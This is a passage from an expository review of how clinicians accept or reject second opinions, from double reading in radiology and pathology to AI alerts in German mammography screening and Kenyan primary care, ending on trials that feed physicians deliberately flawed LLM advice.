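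Sub-specialists usually changed more. For particular abdominal conditions, mostly cancers, they disagreed with about 12 to 50 percent of first reports, and at a children's hospital they had major disagreements with 22 percent. But they have little to add to a task that general radiologists already do well. Sub-specialists who reread 1,081 emergency head scans found only four clinically significant errors.

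Pathologists have reported similar rates. *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading* (Kuijpers, Visser and colleagues, 2015) describes a Dutch scheme in which two laboratories sent difficult or suspicious cell samples to a team of two experts. The experts disagreed with the first diagnosis in 87 of 218 specimens. In 28 specimens (12.8 percent of the total) the disagreement was major, meaning it affected treatment or prognosis or spanned at least two steps on a scale from "non-diagnostic" to "malignant". *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis* (Binmadi, Alhindi and colleagues, 2023) reports a much higher rate at a hospital in Saudi Arabia, where specialists in diseases of the mouth and jaw had major disagreements with 59 of 138 first diagnoses (43 percent). They changed 12 diagnoses from harmless to malignant and two from malignant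 to harmless.

### Counting the second opinion as the truth

Binmadi and colleagues treated the second opinion as the definitive diagnosis in all 59 major disagreements. Geijer and Geijer note that studies of sub-specialists also tended to use the second reader as the reference standard. Under that convention, the second reader is never counted as wrong, so every change counts as a good flip and the disagreement rate is treated as the first reader's error rate.

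Suppose two equally skilled pathologists each classify 90 percent of biopsies correctly as benign or malignant, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18 percent of cases, and each will be right in half of those. A hospital that always adopts the second diagnosis will still be 90 percent accurate, because the second diagnosis fixes as many errors as it introduces. But a study that treated the second diagnosis as the truth would report that review corrected errors in 18 percent of cases.

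Studies can have a milder form of this problem when the reviewers judge their own institution. In Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York reviewed the records of 120 patients who had sought a second opinion there. For 13 patients, a new diagnosis had led to a change of treatment that the reviewers expected to be beneficial. For another 29, the centre had confirmed the diagnosis but changed the treatment to one the reviewers thought better. They judged that two patients were worse off after the second opinion. One had delayed treatment to complete it, and the tumour bled so much that the patient needed a transfusion.

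The reviewers estimated these benefits by imagining a typical patient in each situation, without looking up what happened later. Pairs of reviewers agreed almost perfectly on which treatment changes mattered, but colleagues at one hospital can agree because they share the same habits. Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues recognised this risk and said they were not trying to establish firm rates.

In Pu, Shui and colleagues' (2019) *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection*, 41 Chinese laboratories scored breast tumours for three markers that guide treatment. Second opinions raised agreement with the reference values from 81 to 91 percent. But the study used only 11 specimens, and the 12 pathologists who gave the second opinions came from a national quality-control body and the centres that had set the reference values.

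### Selection by referral

Doctors mostly seek second opinions on cases that already worry them. Most of the cases in Binmadi and colleagues' series came from a surgeon or other clinician who wanted the first diagnosis confirmed or refuted before treatment began. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the 43 percent too high.

*Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites a review by Segnan and colleagues of how often pathologists mistake benign breast lesions for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are confined to the milk ducts. In studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, pathologists misdiagnosed 0 to 3.2 percent of benign lesions as DCIS. In studies made up only of cases selected for a second opinion, the range was 0 to 34.5 percent. Studies of such cases can therefore help a hospital decide whether to review its doubtful cases, but they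 greatly overstate how often ordinary diagnoses are wrong.

### Disputes that tissue can settle

Tissue from a later operation or biopsy can settle the dispute without relying on either reader. Kuijpers and colleagues had usable tissue results for 22 of their 87 disputed specimens, and these supported the expert in 21. In the other case, both the first pathologist and the expert had missed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung.

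The specialists did less well in Alves and Cunha (2018), *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology*. They disagreed with 58 of 153 outside reports on MRI scans for cancer of the womb lining. In the 41 disagreements where tissue was available, the specialist's report was more accurate in 31 and the first report in 10. Two studies in Geijer and Geijer's review fall in between, with sub-specialists right in 84 and 90 percent of the cases that had an independent standard.

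Accepting every correction in Alves and Cunha's 41 disputes would have meant 31 good changes and 10 bad ones. That is a large net gain, but a first reader who could recognise some of the bad corrections would do better still. Some of those ten corrections may have been right when the specialist made them. In most of the ten, the first report had put the cancer at a more advanced stage than the specialist did, and patients could wait up to four months for surgery. Alves and Cunha suggest that some tumours grew during the wait until they matched the first report.

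These percentages cover only the disputes that somebody could check. Kuijpers and colleagues had tissue for about a quarter of their disputes, which were not a random sample. Many of the other patients had benign results and no reason for an operation, while some already had incurable cancer. An expert could have wrongly changed "malignant" to "benign" without anyone finding out.

### Seeing the first report

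Unlike the experts in Kuijpers and colleagues' study, second readers in ordinary practice often know the first diagnosis. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), a randomised trial led by Joann Elmore, tested what difference this makes. Healio (2022) reports that 149 dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin biopsies, diagnosed a set of slides and received the same images more than a year later, this time with a diagnosis from an experienced colleague.

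According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), seeing a colleague's diagnosis swayed dermatopathologists toward it and away from correct diagnoses, despite their expertise. The findings were similar among those who had said that prior diagnoses did not influence them at all. An adviser that sees the first judgment before forming its own will probably leave some errors that it would otherwise have corrected, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the first judgment was right.

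The second reader should get the patient's history and test results, but should give a diagnosis before seeing the first reader's. Some diseases can't be diagnosed from a biopsy alone. Binmadi and colleagues give the example of osteitis fibrosa cystica, a bone disease caused by overactive parathyroid glands, which a pathologist can diagnose from a biopsy only by knowing that the patient has this gland disorder.

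Fingerprint examiners face the same choice. US laboratories require a second examiner to verify a match, though only some also verify other conclusions. Crime Scene Investigator Network's talk transcript *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave examiners' wrong matches to other examiners to verify. The verifiers caught every error under the regular procedure, in which nobody told them that a colleague had already confirmed the match.

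A Scottish case shows how verification can fail. Examiners attributed a fingerprint from a murder scene to Shirley McKie, a police officer on the investigation, and prosecutors charged her with perjury when she denied it was hers. A jury cleared her, and in 2011 a public inquiry concluded that the examiners had been wrong. Critics cited the lack of blind verification. One experiment and one miscarriage of justice do not measure how much blind checking helps, but they suggest the same conclusion as the skin biopsy trial.

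### When a third reader decides

When two readers disagree, hospitals can send the case to a third. In arbitration, the third reader knows what the first two disagree about and rules on that point. In pseudo-arbitration, the third reader diagnoses the case blind, and that diagnosis is the casting vote. Berger and colleagues proposed a similar tie-breaker for disputes between a person and an AI. Geijer and Geijer cite a 1978 study by Hessel and colleagues, who had eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays independently and combined their readings in various ways. Pseudo-arbitration was the most effective method and reduced errors by 37 percent.

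A simpler rule is to act whenever either reader sees something suspicious. In one breast MRI study in the same review, double reading with this rule found 91 percent of cancers, compared with 80 percent for a single reader. But the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 88 to 81 percent.

Always trusting the second reader can miss cancers, even when that reader is right more often. Batohi, Rahim and colleagues looked at 57 cancers that only one of two readers had spotted (*Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, 2013). The second reader had found 69 percent of them, so always following the second reader would have missed about 18.

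The outcomes of cases that arbitration dismisses are harder to learn. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports that third readers at an English screening service ruled on 5,635 disputed mammograms and recalled 1,519 women, of whom 128 had cancer. In Robinson and Johnston's contribution to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology* (2024), consensus meetings in Northern Ireland recalled 312 of 815 women, and 40 cancers were found among those recalled. These figures exclude any cancers missed in the women who were not recalled, which take years of follow-up to find.

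Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women in Norway whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. If either radiologist saw anything suspicious, the case went to a consensus discussion, and a third radiologist joined only if the two could not agree. Of the 3,024 cancers found by screening, 697 (23 percent) had looked suspicious to only one of the two radiologists.

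The two readers disagreed about roughly 35,800 women. After a consensus discussion, 8,810 of them were recalled, and the 697 cancers were found in this group. The other 27,008 were dismissed. Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 340 of the dismissed women, 97 before the next screening and 243 at it. Some of these cancers must have developed after the discussion, so not all of them were missed. But the dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of being diagnosed with cancer before the next screening, compared with women whom both readers had cleared. A single reader's suspicion was therefore still informative after it had been overruled in discussion.

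Only about 2 percent of these disputes led to an immediate cancer diagnosis, or 8 percent among the women recalled by consensus decision. Recalling these women still makes sense because an unnecessary follow-up examination does far less harm than a missed cancer.

### Which second opinions help

*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of choosing which cases get a second opinion and who reads them. In the study, 115 pathologists each diagnosed 60 of 240 breast biopsies without seeing anyone else's diagnosis. Three experts had separately agreed on a reference diagnosis for each biopsy. The researchers then simulated second opinions by combining the readings of every possible group of three pathologists who had seen the same biopsy. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed,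 the third reading decided, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis counted.

The reference standard is still expert opinion, but the experts are not the second readers, so the simulation can detect when a second opinion makes a correct diagnosis wrong as well as when it corrects a wrong one. Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, applied the same method to 240 skin lesions, ranging from ordinary moles to invasive melanoma, with 187 pathologists. Both studies included more difficult cases than a laboratory normally sees, so the error rates are higher than in practice. In the table, "experienced" means reading at least ten breast biopsies a week in the first study and having specialist training or certification in skin pathology in the second.

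| Strategy | Breast biopsies misclassified | Skin lesions misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 24.7% | 47.9% |
| Second opinion on every case | 18.1% | 44.8% |
| Second opinion if the first reader wants one or policy requires it | 19.2% | 45.3% |
| Second opinion only if the first diagnosis is invasive breast cancer, or melanoma beyond the thinnest stage | 23.9% | 48.0% |
| One experienced reader | 21.5% | 40.5% |
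| Experienced readers throughout, second opinion on every case | 14.3% | 36.7% |

Specialist knowledge mattered most for the skin lesions. General pathologists misclassified 52.8 percent of them when working alone and 50.1 percent when other general pathologists gave the second and third opinions. When specialists gave those opinions, the error rate fell to 40.7 percent, almost the same as for a specialist working alone. The general pathologist's reading added nothing to overall accuracy in that arrangement, and the laboratory could have sent the slides straight to a specialist. In both studies, however, further independent readings helped when all the readers were experienced.

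The benefit also depended on the diagnosis. When second readers reviewed every breast biopsy that the first reader had called atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), DCIS or invasive cancer, the share of benign biopsies whose final diagnosis was too serious fell from 12.9 to 6.0 percent. But single readers misclassified 52.2 percent of atypia cases, and no second-opinion strategy brought that figure below 34 percent.

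Reviewing only diagnoses of invasive breast cancer made no significant difference, because pathologists initially misclassified just 3.9 percent of invasive cancers. Yet about two thirds of US pathology laboratories have policies on second opinions, and most of those policies require this review.

In the skin study, the equivalent policy harmed the patients with the most serious disease. When only diagnoses of thicker melanoma got a second opinion, the share of true thicker melanomas that were misclassified rose from 27.9 to 33.6 percent. The reviewers could overturn a correct diagnosis of thicker melanoma but never saw the cases the first reader had missed, so every diagnosis they changed for these patients became wrong. Fewer patients with thin melanoma received too serious a diagnosis, which offset the harm in the overall error rate. A laboratory that verifies only fingerprint matches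 can likewise catch false matches but not missed ones.

The first reader's doubt was a better guide to which cases needed review. For breast biopsies, getting a second opinion only when the reader wanted one or policy required it achieved five sixths of the improvement that came from reviewing every case. But readers also make mistakes they have no doubts about. Kuijpers and colleagues looked at 1,234 cell samples that had a clear tissue result and that the first pathologists had not sent to the experts. The tissue result contradicted the diagnosis in 291 of them (24 percent).

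The experts read a random 100 of these contradicted cases from one of the laboratories, without seeing the original diagnoses. They reached the same diagnosis as the first pathologist in 57, reached the right one in 17, and called the sample atypical or impossible to diagnose in the other 26. Some samples may have missed the tumour, in which case no reader could have found it. Even so, the experts corrected only about one in six of these errors, although their corrections held up in 21 of 22 checked disputes. A laboratory that lets its pathologists choose which cases to send to a specialist should therefore also send a random sample of the rest, without the first diagnosis, and check both readings against tissue when it can.

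## AI systems that correct clinicians in routine care

Records of medical second opinions seldom show whether the first doctor would have accepted the correction. Some clinics now use AI systems that check a decision after the clinician has made it and let the clinician dismiss any objection. Researchers have measured how clinicians responded to these objections in German breast screening and Kenyan primary care.

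### The safety net in German breast screening

In Germany's breast screening programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), known as the PRAIM study, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used viewing software with AI support.

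The software contains two AI features. One tags scans as normal when it finds nothing suspicious, and radiologists can see the tag before they start reading. The other is the safety net, which handles the 1.5 percent of scans that a second model rates as highly suspicious:

1. The radiologist reads the scan without seeing the model's rating.
2. If the radiologist calls the scan suspicious, no alert appears.
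3. If the radiologist calls it normal, the software shows an alert and highlights the suspicious area.
4. The radiologist looks again and either changes the assessment or keeps it.

The radiologist therefore commits to a first judgment before seeing the AI's advice, as in the two-step experiments on reliance. The AI also issues an alert only when its finding differs from the radiologist's, so every alert is a correction.

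The model rated 3,959 scans in the AI group as highly suspicious. Radiologists using the software had already called 1,726 of these suspicious, which left 2,233 scans with an alert. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48 percent). The consensus conferences recalled 541 of the women with accepted alerts, and 204 of those recalled had breast cancer. In one case, neither reader had noticed a 9-millimetre invasive tumour, and both changed their assessment after the alert.

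Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. The true number may be slightly lower, because an alert counted as accepted when the radiologist who saw it changed their mind, even if the other reader had already marked the same scan. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38 percent had cancer, compared with 14.5 percent of all recalled women in the AI group.

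Disagreements in the other direction found far fewer cancers per recall. Radiologists sent 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal to consensus review, which led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. Always accepting the AI's normal tags, which were limited to the scans where it was most confident, would have avoided these recalls but missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues modelled such a policy and estimated that, compared with screening without AI, recalls would be 15 percent lower and the detection rate would still be almost 17 percent higher. Vara, which makes the software, has since obtained European certification for a version that can report clearly normal scans without a radiologist reading them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

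Across the whole study, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, at about the same recall rate. The comparison was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. This put more of the cancers in the control group, so the researchers reweighted the data to correct for it. Vara paid for the study and helped to design and write it. The counts of alerts don't depend on the reweighting, but they cover only the scans that radiologists chose to read with the software.

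### The 1,156 rejected alerts

Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct. As with mammograms dismissed in arbitration, missed cancers may take years to appear. Eisemann and colleagues say the rejections may have prevented needless recalls or may have been missed chances to find cancer early, and they planned to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

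Calculating the radiologists' discernment requires that follow-up. The table shows how much their discernment depends on the missing number. In the table, an alert counts as right if the woman had cancer, and accepted alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis are assumed to be wrong.

| Cancers among the rejected alerts | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
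| 0 | 100% | 43% | 57 points |
| 50 | 80% | 44% | 36 points |
| 219 | 48% | 48% | 0 points |

The last row shows what would have happened if radiologists had accepted alerts at random, because cancer would then have been equally common among accepted and rejected alerts.

Other research suggests that the number is above zero. Eisemann and colleagues cite evidence that AI detects 20 to 40 percent of the interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screenings) that radiologists missed but are visible in hindsight on the earlier scan. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers and found that an AI model marked the correct spot on the earlier scan in 16 of them. In 11 others it marked a wrong spot, so even when a woman does have cancer, an alert can point the radiologist to harmless tissue.

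The number of extra recalls from accepting all the alerts is easier to estimate. If the consensus conferences had recalled the same share of women after rejected alerts as after accepted ones, they would have recalled about 580 more women, an increase of 5 percent. For those recalls to find cancer as often as the programme's ordinary ones, the scans with rejected alerts would need to contain about 84 cancers. A smaller number could still justify the policy, given the harm of missing a cancer.

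In two other screening studies, a radiologist who had just called a scan normal could not dismiss the AI's objection alone. Eisemann and colleagues describe a Hungarian study by Ng and colleagues in which the AI read scans after two radiologists and could refer them for arbitration. This led to the detection of more cancers, most of them aggressive. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI replaced one of the two readers. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist and the AI found 4 percent more cancers and recalled 4 percent fewer women. The German safety net lets the radiologist dismiss the AI's objection alone, which saves work at the consensus conference but leaves the decision to the person whose judgment is in dispute.

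### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Since early 2024, Penda has offered them AI Consult, a tool that sends visit notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o for comment. Language models seem to be stronger than the clinicians, at least on written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* found that the models did well on such cases from Kenya, and cites a study in Rwanda where they outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

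In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can do so without changing anything.

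*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the second version over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
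|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests and investigations | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that clinicians without AI Consult made treatment errors in about 55 percent of visits, because avoiding one error in every 13.9 visits lowers the rate by 7.2 percentage points, and that is a 13 percent reduction. Nearly half of visits therefore still had a treatment error with the tool. The same calculation gives a diagnostic error rate of about 35 percent without it.

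The raters judged care only from written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings more than it improves the care. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the researchers.

The tool also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, logging the alerts they would have received. Penda could then calculate the share of visits in each group that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first month, this rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, found them generally good and concluded that clinicians were often ignoring sound advice.

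In response, Penda had respected colleagues explain cases in which an alert had helped, coaches contact clinicians who seldom acted on alerts, and managers show each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking. The left-in-red rate fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The share of visits in which the first draft of the notes triggered a red alert also fell, from 45 to 35 percent, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some of the mistakes.

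The left-in-red rate measures compliance, so clinicians who deferred to every alert would get a perfect score. The model that raises an alert also determines whether a revision has resolved it. Pushing the rate down is sensible while almost all the alerts are good, but it would train clinicians to keep deferring if the model got worse.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult made patients better off. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics to work with or without it between April and July 2025, and analysed outcomes for 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription.

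Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI group and 94 (2.0 percent) in the control group. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 percent of the AI group's patients but only 9 percent of the control group's. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the result was compatible with anything from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

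Clinicians with the AI tool wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate rating from experts were 74 percent higher in the AI group for the diagnosis and 71 percent higher for the treatment plan.

### Which corrections clinicians followed

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the quality of the advice, recorded whether the clinician had followed it, and judged whether that decision was justified. Agweyu and colleagues present the results in a flow diagram, with counts that show how acceptance varied with the quality of the advice.

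| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 (26%) | 234 (47%) | 130 (26%) |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 (12%) | 298 (70%) | 76 (18%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 (19%) | 14 (45%) | 11 (35%) |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 (27%) | 2 (18%) | 6 (55%) |
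| All | 1,000 | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) |

The first two rows contain 918 alerts with good advice, and the two rows of unsafe advice contain 42. Clinicians were no more likely to fully follow good advice (20 percent) than unsafe advice (21 percent). They did reject unsafe advice outright more often, 40 percent of the time compared with 22 percent for good advice. That gap is 18 points, but with only 42 unsafe alerts, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33 points.

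Clinicians' outright refusals protected patients from 17 pieces of unsafe advice but also deprived them of 206 pieces of good advice. By the rule for accepting corrections, these refusals were worthwhile only if following unsafe advice does more than 12 times as much damage as refusing good advice. That is conceivable for a dangerous drug but unlikely for most primary care. A clinician who followed every alert would have followed about 22 good pieces of advice for each unsafe one.

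The panel judged that 71.6 percent of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified. About two thirds of those were cases where the clinician had followed the advice partly:

| What the clinician did | Decisions | Judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 (8%) |

These judgments are not fully independent, because the same panel rated both the advice and the clinician's response to it. Physicians who have just called a recommendation appropriate will tend to see any departure from it as a mistake. The panel also worked from records, while the clinician had examined the patient. A recommendation can be "safe and appropriate" without correcting a real error, so the 92 percent of alerts with good advice is an upper estimate of how often the clinician's first judgment needed changing.

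An earlier review seems to show clinicians doing worse than chance at choosing which advice to use. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians examine 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had asked the first version of AI Consult for detailed advice. The model gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and at least part of that advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of them (58 percent). When the advice could have reduced a risk in the clinician's first draft, the clinician used it only 22 percent of the time.

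Most of that gap may come from how the researchers counted. They audited the most serious cases of harmful advice and found that in most of them the model had endorsed, or failed to mention, a mistake already in the clinician's draft. A clinician who leaves such a mistake in place has not accepted a correction, and counts as following bad advice only under the older convention for measuring over-reliance. The 22 percent covers real corrections, since using the advice meant changing the draft. The comparison therefore mostly shows that clinicians left their drafts alone, which they did in 62 percent of the visits.

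### Why clinicians reject good corrections

People who receive too many unimportant warnings start dismissing them unread, a problem called alert fatigue. Korom and colleagues encountered it while testing AI Consult. Early versions raised red alerts whenever the patient's history was incomplete, by a standard that would have required clinicians to document far more than they normally did. Because of a bug, closing one alert could also trigger another before the clinician had finished writing. Penda fixed the bug and relaxed the standard.

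Even so, more than a third of visits produced a red alert, while the German safety net showed an alert for fewer than 1 percent of scans. A radiologist has time to study alerts that rare. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 99 seconds for scans the safety net had flagged and 30 seconds for scans the AI had neither flagged nor tagged as normal. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that use of a language model tool in an emergency department declined steadily over four weeks.

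Fatigue is unlikely to be the main explanation at Penda, though. Clinicians left most alerts unresolved even in the first month, and they acted on more of them once the coaching began, even though by then they had seen many more. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason full acceptance was so low.

Time was a more practical obstacle, as the median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes. When Penda tested alerts that appeared only as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, too late to correct the prescription. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using the first version thought its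 detailed advice was too long for a busy clinic and mostly chose a one-paragraph summary instead. They also tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, which left their confident errors unchecked.

Clinicians refuse some of the model's advice because they have information it lacks. The model sometimes recommended tests the clinics could not perform or drugs they did not stock. In one case it treated a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. In another it misread "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A clinician is right to overrule such advice, or can supply the missing fact and ask again.

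Such mistakes were rare. In Agweyu and colleagues' review of the 2024 visits, 99 percent of the model's responses agreed with local guidelines. But the researchers think a few poorly fitting answers made clinicians distrust the rest, and clinicians interviewed at Penda said these answers had reduced their confidence in the tool. If so, a wrong correction also does harm by making clinicians refuse right ones later.

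Clinicians might discount the advice even if it always fitted. In judge-adviser experiments, a person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Psychologists measure the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the person moves. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. People commonly move less than halfway, even when averaging the two estimates would be more accurate. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and a common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not all the reasons for the adviser's.

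Clinicians partly followed 57 percent of the alerts, which loosely resembles moving partway toward a better estimate. Moving partway always helps when the answer is a number between the two estimates, but partly following a correction to a treatment plan may not. A clinician who accepts that a child's cough is viral but still prescribes the antibiotic has made the same prescribing error. The trial found no change in how often clinicians gave antibiotics to patients with fever, which the researchers suggest may reflect a deeply ingrained habit.

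People who discount advice rely on it too little, and learning the adviser's track record can fix this. Penda's coaching took roughly this approach by showing clinicians cases in which the alerts had been right. That would not help them recognise the unsafe alerts, which made up 42 in 1,000.

### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

AI Consult could improve diagnoses and treatment plans without measurably improving patient outcomes, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. In the 2025 study, 4.3 percent of patients in the comparison group who gave outcome information said they were not feeling better, against 3.8 percent in the AI group, and the difference was not significant. Raters had found treatment errors in roughly half of those visits, so the great majority of errors cannot have led to a lasting illness that a follow-up call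 would detect.

The trial was also designed to detect a very large effect, a fall in treatment failure from 2 percent to 1, which would have been hard to achieve. As a rough calculation, suppose that 35 percent of visits produced a red alert, as at the end of the 2025 study, and that treatment fails equally often with and without one. Clinicians fully followed 19.5 percent of alerts, or about 7 percent of all visits. If this had prevented every failure in those visits, the overall rate would have dropped only from 2 percent to 1.86. Also preventing every failure in visits where clinicians partly followed the advice would have brought it to 1.46. Failures are probably more common in visits with a red alert, so the possible benefit is probably larger, but halving the failure rate would still have required nearly everything to go right.

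The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. That range excludes a large benefit but includes benefits that would matter to a network with more than a thousand visits a day. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

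Some benefits also appear only after the 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri, who heard an unusual whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed it and started treatment. On an ordinary day, Njeri says, "That child would have just gone home." If the infant had gone home, they might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no treatment failure. The harm from high blood pressure and diabetes takes even longer to appear.

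The tool's true effect may also have been larger than the difference between the groups. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned. The earlier rollout had ended only four days before the trial began, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from months of alerts.

In breast screening, too, AI has improved detection more clearly than prevention. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,915 women, AI helped decide which scans needed two readers. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, and standard double reading caught 73.8 percent. But the rate of interval cancers, a closer measure of what patients care about, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

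One reason is that some of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms. Of the 204 cancers found through the German safety net, 61 were DCIS. Only some of these would become invasive if left alone, but a biopsy confirms all of them as correct detections. An alert can therefore correctly identify a cancer and still lead to treatment the woman did not need.

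## Experiments that give doctors wrong advice on purpose

Only 42 of the 1,000 alerts that physicians reviewed at Penda contained unsafe advice, too few to measure precisely how well clinicians catch it. Some researchers therefore give doctors written cases or scans with known diagnoses and replace some of the adviser's right answers with wrong ones. They then know which advice a doctor should refuse, without waiting years for a missed cancer to appear.

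The measured harm of wrong advice depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose 70 percent of doctors would diagnose a case correctly alone, 90 percent with right advice and 60 percent with wrong advice. Accuracy with wrong advice is 30 points lower than with right advice, but 20 of those points reflect the benefit of right advice, and accuracy is only 10 points lower than with no advice.

### Trained physicians and false diagnoses

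Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

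*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) gives the example of a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation was instead amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and it cited an electrical test of her muscles that was nowhere in the case. A physician could have caught this error just by looking for the test in the notes.

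Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with some flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5 and 76.1 percent of the time, respectively.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, their first-choice accuracy on the flawed cases differed by about 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only those who consulted it, the gap among them was about 41 points.

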